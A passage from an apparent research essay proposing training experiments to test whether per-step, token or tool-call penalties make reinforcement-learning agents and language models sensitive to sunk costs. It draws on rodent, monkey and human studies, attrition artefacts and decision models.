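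Training on human behaviour doesn't reliably produce human biases either. Centaur learned from people's choices in many psychology experiments, yet it was the only model in the fishing game that gave up too soon. Molinaro and colleagues note that it often failed to choose one of the available options and had to try again, so its switching may reflect erratic behaviour more than a decision to cut its losses.

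All four studies tested finished models and did not vary the penalties used in training. If a model persists too long, the cause could be the human text it learned from, a tendency to repeat itself, or a penalty on tokens and tool calls. If it shows no bias, textbook warnings about sunk costs in its training text could be masking a bias that such penalties created. The agents trained from scratch were not trained on human text, so their behaviour is easier to trace to their training, but that training did not penalise steps. To attribute a bias to the penalties, an experimenter would have to train copies of the same agent with and without them.

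## Training experiments that would test the prediction

An experiment needs agents that differ only in their training penalties, and a measure that distinguishes the effect of past costs from all other effects. Neuroscientists who thought they had such a measure for animals ended up in a dispute over it, and the same dispute could easily arise with artificial agents.

### How ignoring past cost can look like honouring it

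In 2018, Brian Sweis and colleagues reported that mice, rats and people all became less willing to abandon a reward the longer they had waited for it. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the researchers tested 32 mice and later 10 rats in a maze called Restaurant Row, which had four food counters, each serving a different flavour. At each counter, a tone signalled a wait of up to 30 seconds. The countdown started only when the animal moved from an "offer zone" to a "wait zone", and the animal could leave at any time. People did a similar task on a computer, waiting for short videos.

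The researchers compared waits with the same time remaining. An animal that accepts a 15-second wait and stays for five seconds has ten seconds left, and so does one that accepts a 25-second wait and stays for 15. All three species were more likely to wait out the last ten seconds if they had already waited longer.

Ott, Masset and colleagues (2022), in *Apparent sunk cost effect in rational agents*, showed that an agent that ignores past waiting can produce the same pattern. Their simulated agent is willing to wait 18 seconds on average, but this willingness varies from trial to trial and drifts randomly during the wait. The agent accepts an offer if its willingness exceeds the wait, and quits if it drops below the time remaining. In a million simulated trials, the agent was more likely to finish when it had already waited longer, even with the same time left.

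The cause is attrition. Trials that start with low willingness tend to end early, so the trials that reach 15 seconds are mostly ones in which the agent was keen from the start. Suppose a corridor agent is keen on half of its runs and never quits, and is lukewarm on the other half, with a 10% chance of quitting at every step. With ten steps to go, it finishes 67% of the time if it has just started and 83% of the time if it has already walked ten steps. Past cost plays no part in its decisions. (These figures, and the others in this section that have no named source, are calculations.)

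Redish, Abram and colleagues, including Sweis, rejected this explanation in a reply, *Sunk cost sensitivity during change-of-mind decisions* (2022). They ran the model with many combinations of its two noise settings and found that the size of the apparent sunk-cost effect was unrelated to the amount of attrition. They also argued that the model has sensitivity to past waiting built in, because the level at which the agent quits falls by one second every second, which makes quitting harder as time passes.

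Neither argument is convincing. The level of willingness at which the agent quits equals the time remaining. With ten seconds left it is ten, whether the agent has waited five seconds or 15. If two trials have the same time remaining and the same current willingness, they have the same chance of finishing, so the model's past-cost slope is zero. The reply's measure of attrition also covers only differences in willingness at the start of the trial, although Ott and colleagues had pointed out that attrition acts on the later drift too. Willingness has no tendency to drift upward, but trials in which it falls far enough end early and drop out of the comparison.

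The reply is stronger on the animal data. The model could match the rodents' apparent sensitivity to past waiting only with an incorrect relationship between the time left to wait and their chance of finishing. Time spent in the offer zone had no effect on the animals' persistence, and past waiting had a weaker effect when rats could predict the delay. *Sensitivity to Sunk Costs Depends on Attention to the Delay* (Kazinka, MacDonald and Redish, 2021) reports the effect among people doing the standard video task online, but not among those who also had to click a button whenever it changed colour.

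These results count against one simple model, but attrition could still explain much of the pattern. For example, people who are busy with a button may reconsider less often, which would leave less variation for attrition to act on. Redish and colleagues found that past waiting mattered mainly when the remaining delay was longer than the animal would usually accept, but they saw the same thing in the model. So the curves alone can't show whether the animals were sensitive to the time they had already waited.

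### When elapsed time predicts remaining time

Time already spent can also help predict how much time remains. Watzek and Brosnan's monkeys had to track the target for one second on half of the trials, five seconds on a quarter and seven seconds on the rest. The average time remaining was therefore 3.5 seconds at the start. It rose to five seconds after one second without a reward, and fell to two seconds after five.

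A monkey that had already tracked the target for five seconds was right to continue, because a new trial would take longer on average than finishing the current one. Persisting at that point would be a response to remaining cost. When the screen's background changed colour to mark these moments, the odds of giving up on the long trials rose by a factor of 2.4 to 2.9 in capuchins and 1.3 to 1.5 in rhesus monkeys. Uncertainty about the remaining time therefore explained only part of their persistence.

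An agent with a hidden countdown could also have a good reason to consider the steps it has already taken, because they help it estimate how many remain. The experimenter can remove that reason by displaying the remaining steps or by giving every step the same chance of being the last. If that chance is 10%, the agent always has ten steps to go on average, however many it has taken.

### Assigning past cost at random

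Random assignment of past cost solves the attrition problem only if subjects can't drop out before incurring it. Bogdanov, Devine and colleagues (2026) came close to this with human participants in *Throwing good effort after bad*. They asked 36 people in a laboratory and 89 online whether to invest in "projects" by solving arithmetic problems. Some projects turned out to need another problem, and participants saw its difficulty and the project's updated chance of success before deciding whether to continue.

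People were more willing to continue a project than to start one with the same difficulty and odds. If the remaining problem was hard, they were also more willing to continue after a hard problem than after an easier one. But they could only continue projects they had chosen to start, and they would tend to start projects on trials when their interest in the task was high. The analysis allowed for stable differences between people but not for these changes in interest from trial to trial. Making the first problem compulsory would remove this bias.

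Bogdanov and colleagues also distinguish between continuing a project and choosing among options that are already available. They studied only continuation, and they cite failed attempts to replicate an effect of mental effort on choices among available options. The two-door test involves that kind of choice, so an experiment on persistence can't replace it. The three proposals below test both persistence and choice.

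### Proposal 1: two corridors and a free choice

Each agent trains in two corridors, a one-step corridor that ends at a red door and a 20-step corridor that ends at a blue door. It can only walk forward, and both doors give a reward of 1. The experimenter alternates the corridors so that each agent opens both doors equally often, and swaps the colours for half of the agents. Separate groups train with penalties of 0, 0.02 and 0.04 per step.

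The agent also needs practice at comparing doors, since the preliminary pigeon experiment may have failed because the pigeons lacked it. In a separate room with no corridor, the agent learns to choose among doors of other colours with rewards between 0.8 and 1.2. These doors later serve as a scale for measuring how much it values the red and blue doors. If the agent treats blue as equal to a door worth 1.1 and red as equal to a door worth 1.0, it overvalues blue by 0.1.

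For the test, the experimenter freezes the network's weights and puts the agent in the room with the red and blue doors. Recurrent agents can adapt within a run even with frozen weights, so each test run starts with an empty memory and contains a single choice.

The group without a penalty is essential because the corridors differ in length as well as cost. In the earlier model of shared features, an agent that recognises only the doors in the test room chooses by the doors' own values:

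| Step penalty | Red door's own value | Blue door's own value | Blue minus red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.045 | −0.288 |
| 0.02 | 0.340 | 0.236 | −0.104 |
| 0.04 | 0.347 | 0.427 | +0.081 |

At a penalty of 0.02, agents still choose red. The penalty has moved their valuation towards blue, but not enough to outweigh the effect of length. They switch to blue at a penalty of about 0.031, so an experimenter who tested only 0.02 might wrongly conclude that the prediction had failed. Comparing groups trained under different penalties removes the effect of length. Between penalties of 0 and 0.04, the difference in past cost between the doors rises by 19 × 0.04 = 0.76 and the difference in their values rises by 0.369, so the past-cost slope is 0.48.

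A further check uses two corridors of 20 steps, only one of which has a penalty. The same model predicts almost the same slope in this setup. The experimenter should also test each agent in a plain room and in one decorated like the corridors, because the model predicts the opposite preference if only the shared features carry over.

### Proposal 2: a wait that changes at random

Ott and colleagues proposed a way to separate past waiting from the value of an offer. At a random moment during the wait, the experimenter replaces the remaining wait with a new one unrelated to the original. In their simulations, this removed the false sunk-cost effect from an agent that ignored past waiting. An effect remained in an agent they had programmed to become willing to wait one second longer for every second it had waited.

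Their design assumes that the original offer no longer affects the subject after the change. It also works best if nobody can quit before the change. A version for artificial agents can make the early wait compulsory. The agent loses 0.02 reward per step for 5, 15 or 25 steps. It then sees a new remaining wait of 5, 10 or 20 steps, drawn independently, and an offer of a random reward for leaving at once. The reward for waiting until the end is always 1.

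With ten steps left, continuing is worth 1 − 10 × 0.02 = 0.8 without discounting. An unbiased agent should therefore accept any offer above 0.8, whether it has waited five steps or 25. If an agent's lowest acceptable offer rises from 0.80 after five steps to 0.90 after 25, the slope is 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25, where 0.40 is the total penalty for the 20 extra steps.

Only the first decision after the change should count, because attrition can affect later ones again. The run as a whole should also have no deadline, because steps already taken would then leave fewer for later. The lukewarm agent from the attrition example would pass this test, because with compulsory waiting it is as likely to be keen after ten steps as at the start. Its chance of finishing the next ten steps is therefore 67% in both cases.

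Some agents should train with these random changes and others with ordinary countdowns. An agent that has never seen a countdown change might respond to the past only because the situation is new to it.

A variant tests whether the agent uses cost as evidence of quality. The agent sees the prize's quality only at the entrance, as in the example of the forgetful agent. During training, one group can decline a corridor after seeing the prize and its cost, while another must walk down whichever corridor it gets. In the test, the experimenter assigns the corridors and secretly replaces each prize with one of random quality. A forgetful agent should have a slope of about 0.5 if it could decline corridors during training and zero if it could not.

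Agents that could decline during training may rely on cost only when they have a choice. The experimenter should therefore also let them choose their corridors in the test and replace the prizes after they set off.

### Proposal 3: copies of one language model

The third experiment uses copies of a single checkpoint (a saved version of a model) so that they all start with the same habits learned from human text.

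The copies of the model train on the same tasks for the same number of updates, but with different penalties for tool calls. One group has no penalty, and a second has a fixed penalty for every call. A third has a penalty only after a set number of calls, and a fourth has one only up to a set number. A parallel set of groups can penalize tokens instead. All of these groups should divide each response's loss by the same constant. Dividing by the response's own length can make a model more persistent after it has used more calls or tokens, so that method should be tested in a separate group.

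Before and after training, the experimenter gives each copy of the model pairs of work histories. Both histories in a pair lead to the same findings, stage of the task and options, but one contains two tool calls and the other ten. Extra reading material in the two-call history makes the two equal in length. The model then chooses between finishing its current approach and switching to another, and is told the number of calls and the chance of success for each.

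The histories should include real work as well as fabricated records. For the real work, the model can make the calls itself, with the tools set up to return the same findings after two calls or ten. The model shouldn't be able to quit before the choice, for the same reason as in the waiting task.

Suppose that the original checkpoint continues 8 percentage points more often after ten calls than after two. After training, the difference is 9 points in the copies without a charge and 20 points in the copies with a fixed charge. The estimated effect of the charge is then 20 − 9 = 11 points. The 8 points were already there before the experiment, and one more came from training in general. (The percentages are invented.)

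The fixed charge provides the clearest test because past calls never affect the charge for the next one. Under a budget or a capped charge, a model may have learned to respond to past calls for good reason. If it still responds to them after the experimenter tells it that calls are now free, it has carried the habit over to a setting where that reason no longer applies.

None of this tests the original prediction, so the same copies also need a free choice between two databases. During training, they use both databases, which are equally reliable. One returns results after a single call, and the other takes eight calls to get through its menus. The experimenter assigns the database for each task. In the test, both return results after one call, and the copies can choose either. Swapping the databases' names between copies controls for any preference for a name, and testing the original checkpoint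 shows whether the model already associated difficult access with better information.

### What to vary and what each mechanism predicts

The first two proposals take little enough compute to repeat with many settings. Eight settings are worth varying: the size of the penalty, its shape, whether the agent chose its path in training, whether its input includes a step count, how much memory it has, the lookahead parameter λ, the relationship between cost and quality, and the length of training.

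Letting the agent choose its path also changes how often it visits each door. The experimenter can separate the two effects by pairing each agent that chooses with another that has to follow the same sequence of corridors. Both agents then visit each door equally often, so any difference in their preferences comes from having a choice.

The table gives the past-cost slopes that the earlier models imply. The standard conditions differ by column. In the cost-as-evidence column, the agent could decline prizes in training, has forgotten their quality and can see the cost of reaching them. "Same" means the same slope as under standard conditions, and a dash means the change doesn't apply.

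| Condition | Shared features | Unfinished learning | State aliasing | Cost as evidence | Capped penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test that should reveal it | Free choice | Free choice | Either | Continue or quit | Continue or quit |
| Standard conditions | +0.48 or −0.48 | Either sign | Either sign | +0.5 | Up to +1 |
| Penalty doubled | Same | Varies | Varies | Same | Same |
| Path forced in training | Same | Nearer 0 | Varies | 0 | Same |
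| Step count hidden | Same | Same | Varies | 0 | 0 |
| Better memory | Same | Same | Nearer 0 | Nearer 0 | Same |
| λ close to 1 | Same | Varies | Nearer 0 where paths merge later | Same | Same |
| Costlier prizes are worse | — | — | Can reverse | Down to −0.5 or lower | Same |
| Different penalty shape | Larger if the last steps cost most | Varies | Varies | Same | 0 if linear, negative with a budget |
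| Much longer training | Same | 0 | Same | Same | Same |

If the agent learns exactly and the penalty is linear, the predicted slope is zero in every case. The entries for a hidden step count apply to an agent that can't keep count in its memory. An agent with a positive slope under a capped penalty is responding correctly.

Doubling the penalty leaves several slopes unchanged because a slope is measured per unit of past cost. The part of the difference in value between the doors that isn't caused by length should still double. If that difference is the same at every penalty, including zero, the penalty isn't responsible for it.

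The table omits one mechanism, subtracting a fast-moving average from each reward, which is easy to switch off. It produced a slope of about 0.08 in the earlier example with two five-step corridors. Running the free-choice test with and without this kind of normalisation would show whether it matters in practice.

Combinations of rows can identify a mechanism, but no single row can. For example, if the slope disappears when the experimenter forces the path in training, and also when the agent's memory improves, the results point to cost as evidence. If the slope persists through both changes and much longer training, the results point to shared features, especially if the slope reverses when the test room resembles the corridors.

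### Simulating an agent that ignores the past

Before looking at the trained agents' results, the experimenter should run the whole analysis on a simulated agent that considers only future rewards and costs. The simulated agent's choices need realistic noise, because if it never reversed a choice, the simulation would show no attrition. The experimenter can match the noise to how inconsistently the trained agents choose when repeatedly offered the same options.

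Any slope the analysis finds in the simulated agent comes from the method. In the attrition example, an ordinary comparison of early and late steps shows an effect of 16 percentage points where none exists. The same analysis should also recover a slope that the experimenter programmed into another simulated agent. Otherwise, a result of zero from the trained agents might mean only that the test is too weak.

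### Counting agents instead of choices

One agent can choose blue every time because of a trivial difference in its estimates, so a thousand of its choices provide little more information than a single choice. The experiment therefore needs many agents, each trained from a different random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the random events in training.

With five seeds, even a unanimous preference for the costly door isn't statistically significant at the usual 5% level, because five unbiased agents would all pick the same door in one experiment out of 16. If biased training makes 65% of agents prefer the costly door, the experimenter needs about 85 agents for an 80% chance of detecting the bias at that level. If the true figure is 60%, the experimenter needs about 195. Training that many is affordable for small agents in corridors but not for most language models.

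The experimenter can learn more from each agent by measuring its values as well as its choices. The critic's estimates for the two doors measure the size of a preference, so the experimenter can tell a difference of 0.0001 from one of 0.1. They also help locate the bias. If the critic's estimates are equal but the actor reliably picks blue, the actor may have settled on blue early in training. In methods without a critic, such as GRPO, the experimenter can instead measure the preference by varying the alternative's stated cost until the model is equally likely to choose either option.

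For language models, only a few training runs per penalty may be practical. The sample size for estimating the penalty's effect is still the number of runs, however many responses each trained model produces.

### Fitting a charge for giving up

The sunk-cost model of Kleinberg and colleagues, with its charge for quitting, provides a convenient way to measure persistence. They call the ratio of this charge to past cost λ, but η avoids confusion with the lookahead parameter. For the waiting task, a version with random choice is

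P(continue) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Q − b + h + ηC) / τ)).

Q is the true value of continuing, b is the offer to leave and C is the past cost. The number τ sets how random the choices are, h is a constant reluctance to switch, and η is the past-cost slope. If η is 0.25 and h is zero, the lowest offer the agent will accept rises by 0.25 for each unit of past cost. The experimenter knows Q, b and C, and finds the values of h, η and τ that best fit the choices. Without h, an agent that merely tends to repeat its last action would seem to be influenced by past costs.

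This charge can make an agent continue when it expects to lose money. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a slot machine with a one-in-three chance of paying $10. The first play costs $3 and the second costs $4. An unbiased agent plays once, for an expected gain of about 33 cents. If an agent with η = 1/3 loses the first time, it counts quitting as a loss of $1 and playing again as an expected loss of only 67 cents, so it plays again.

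An agent that foresees this won't play at all, because the two plays together lose 11 cents on average. An experimenter who looked only at quitting would miss the effect of the bias on this agent, so tests that let agents choose whether to start should record that choice too.

The losses also depend on whether the agent foresees its own bias. If it doesn't, they can grow exponentially with the length of the task. In the paper's example of a long chain of stages, the expected loss is 4.4 times the reward when η = 1/3 and n = 12. An agent that foresees its bias never has a negative expected payoff, and it falls short of the best possible result by at most η/(1 + η) of the reward, which is a quarter when η = 1/3.

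Kawase and Nakayoshi (2026), in *Sequential Selling with Sunk Cost Bias*, apply a similar charge to someone selling a car who gets one offer a day and pays for parking until it is sold. They compare three kinds of seller. An optimistic seller expects to be unbiased from tomorrow on (Kleinberg and colleagues call this kind naive). A naive seller expects today's bias to stay the same, and a sophisticated one knows that it will grow. In their example, the seller has 12 days, parking costs 1 a day, η is 1 and each offer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8:

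| Seller | Lowest acceptable offer, day 1 | Lowest acceptable offer, day 6 | Expected profit | Largest possible loss from the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 4.0 | 9.0 | 3.12 | 55 |
| Naive | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.00 | 0 |
| Sophisticated | 2.3 | 2.3 | 4.76 | 11 |

The last column is calculated from their formulas and allows for any pattern of offers over the 12 days. In general, the optimistic seller's largest loss grows with the square of the number of days, while the sophisticated seller's grows in proportion to the number of days.

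By day 6, the optimistic seller is waiting for a higher price than anyone will ever offer. The naive seller behaves exactly like an unbiased one because the charge is the same whether the sale happens today or later, so it cancels out. The sophisticated seller sells sooner than an unbiased one to stop the charge from growing, and acts as if parking cost twice as much.

The same bias can therefore make an agent persist longer, give up sooner or behave normally. An experimenter who recorded only the day of sale would detect no bias in the naive seller, and could mistake the sophisticated seller's bias for an unusually strong dislike of parking fees. The naive seller's value estimates would reveal the bias, since they fall by η for each unit of past cost even though its choices don't change. This is another reason to measure the critic's values, and to check them against the agent's choices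 before interpreting a slope in them as a preference.

The fitted charge describes an agent's behaviour but doesn't identify its cause. A forgetful agent that treats cost as evidence could have the same η as an agent with a capped penalty, and only the manipulations in the prediction table can distinguish them.

### Looking inside the agents

Researchers can also check whether an agent's memory contains the information an explanation requires. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) did this kind of work in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, using ForageWorld, a simulated landscape of 96 × 96 squares where agents must find food and water, sleep and avoid predators. Each agent sees only a small area around itself. The researchers trained recurrent networks as agents with PPO, then froze their weights and tested them in landscapes the agents had never seen.

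The team fitted a statistical model to the agents' choices of which food patch to revisit. The agents preferred patches where they had seen more food and that they had visited more recently, and avoided those where they had met more predators. They also mildly preferred patches where they had spent more time.

That last preference looks like a response to past investment, but the agents decided how long to stay and may have stayed longer in better patches. The statistical model only partly corrects for this by including the amount of food seen. The proposed experiments could use the same method and include the cost of reaching each door or patch, and assigning that cost at random would remove the ambiguity.

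To test what the agents' memories contained, the team then trained a linear decoder to work out an agent's position from its network activity. They trained the decoder on the first three quarters of each run and tested it on the last quarter. It could recover positions from 50 to 100 steps in the past, and predict positions equally far ahead, better than chance. When the agents were trained without an extra task that required them to report their own position, the decoder did no better than chance and the agents did worse in large landscapes.

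An experimenter could train two decoders on the forgetful agent in the waiting task, one for the cost already incurred and one for the prize's original quality. If the agent uses cost as evidence, the cost should be easy to decode and the quality hard, and agents that remember less about quality should have larger slopes. Also training the agent to report the prize's quality should then improve its memory and shrink the slope.

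Successful decoding shows that the information is present, but not that the agent uses it. To test whether it does, the experimenter could alter the network's activity so that the decoder outputs a higher past cost, while keeping the display the same. If the agent then leaves only for a larger offer, its record of past cost is affecting its choice. The shared-features explanation predicts a different effect, a preference between the doors in the two-door room. The agent starts there with an empty memory, so it has no record of past cost to alter, and any preference must come from how it responds to the doors themselves.
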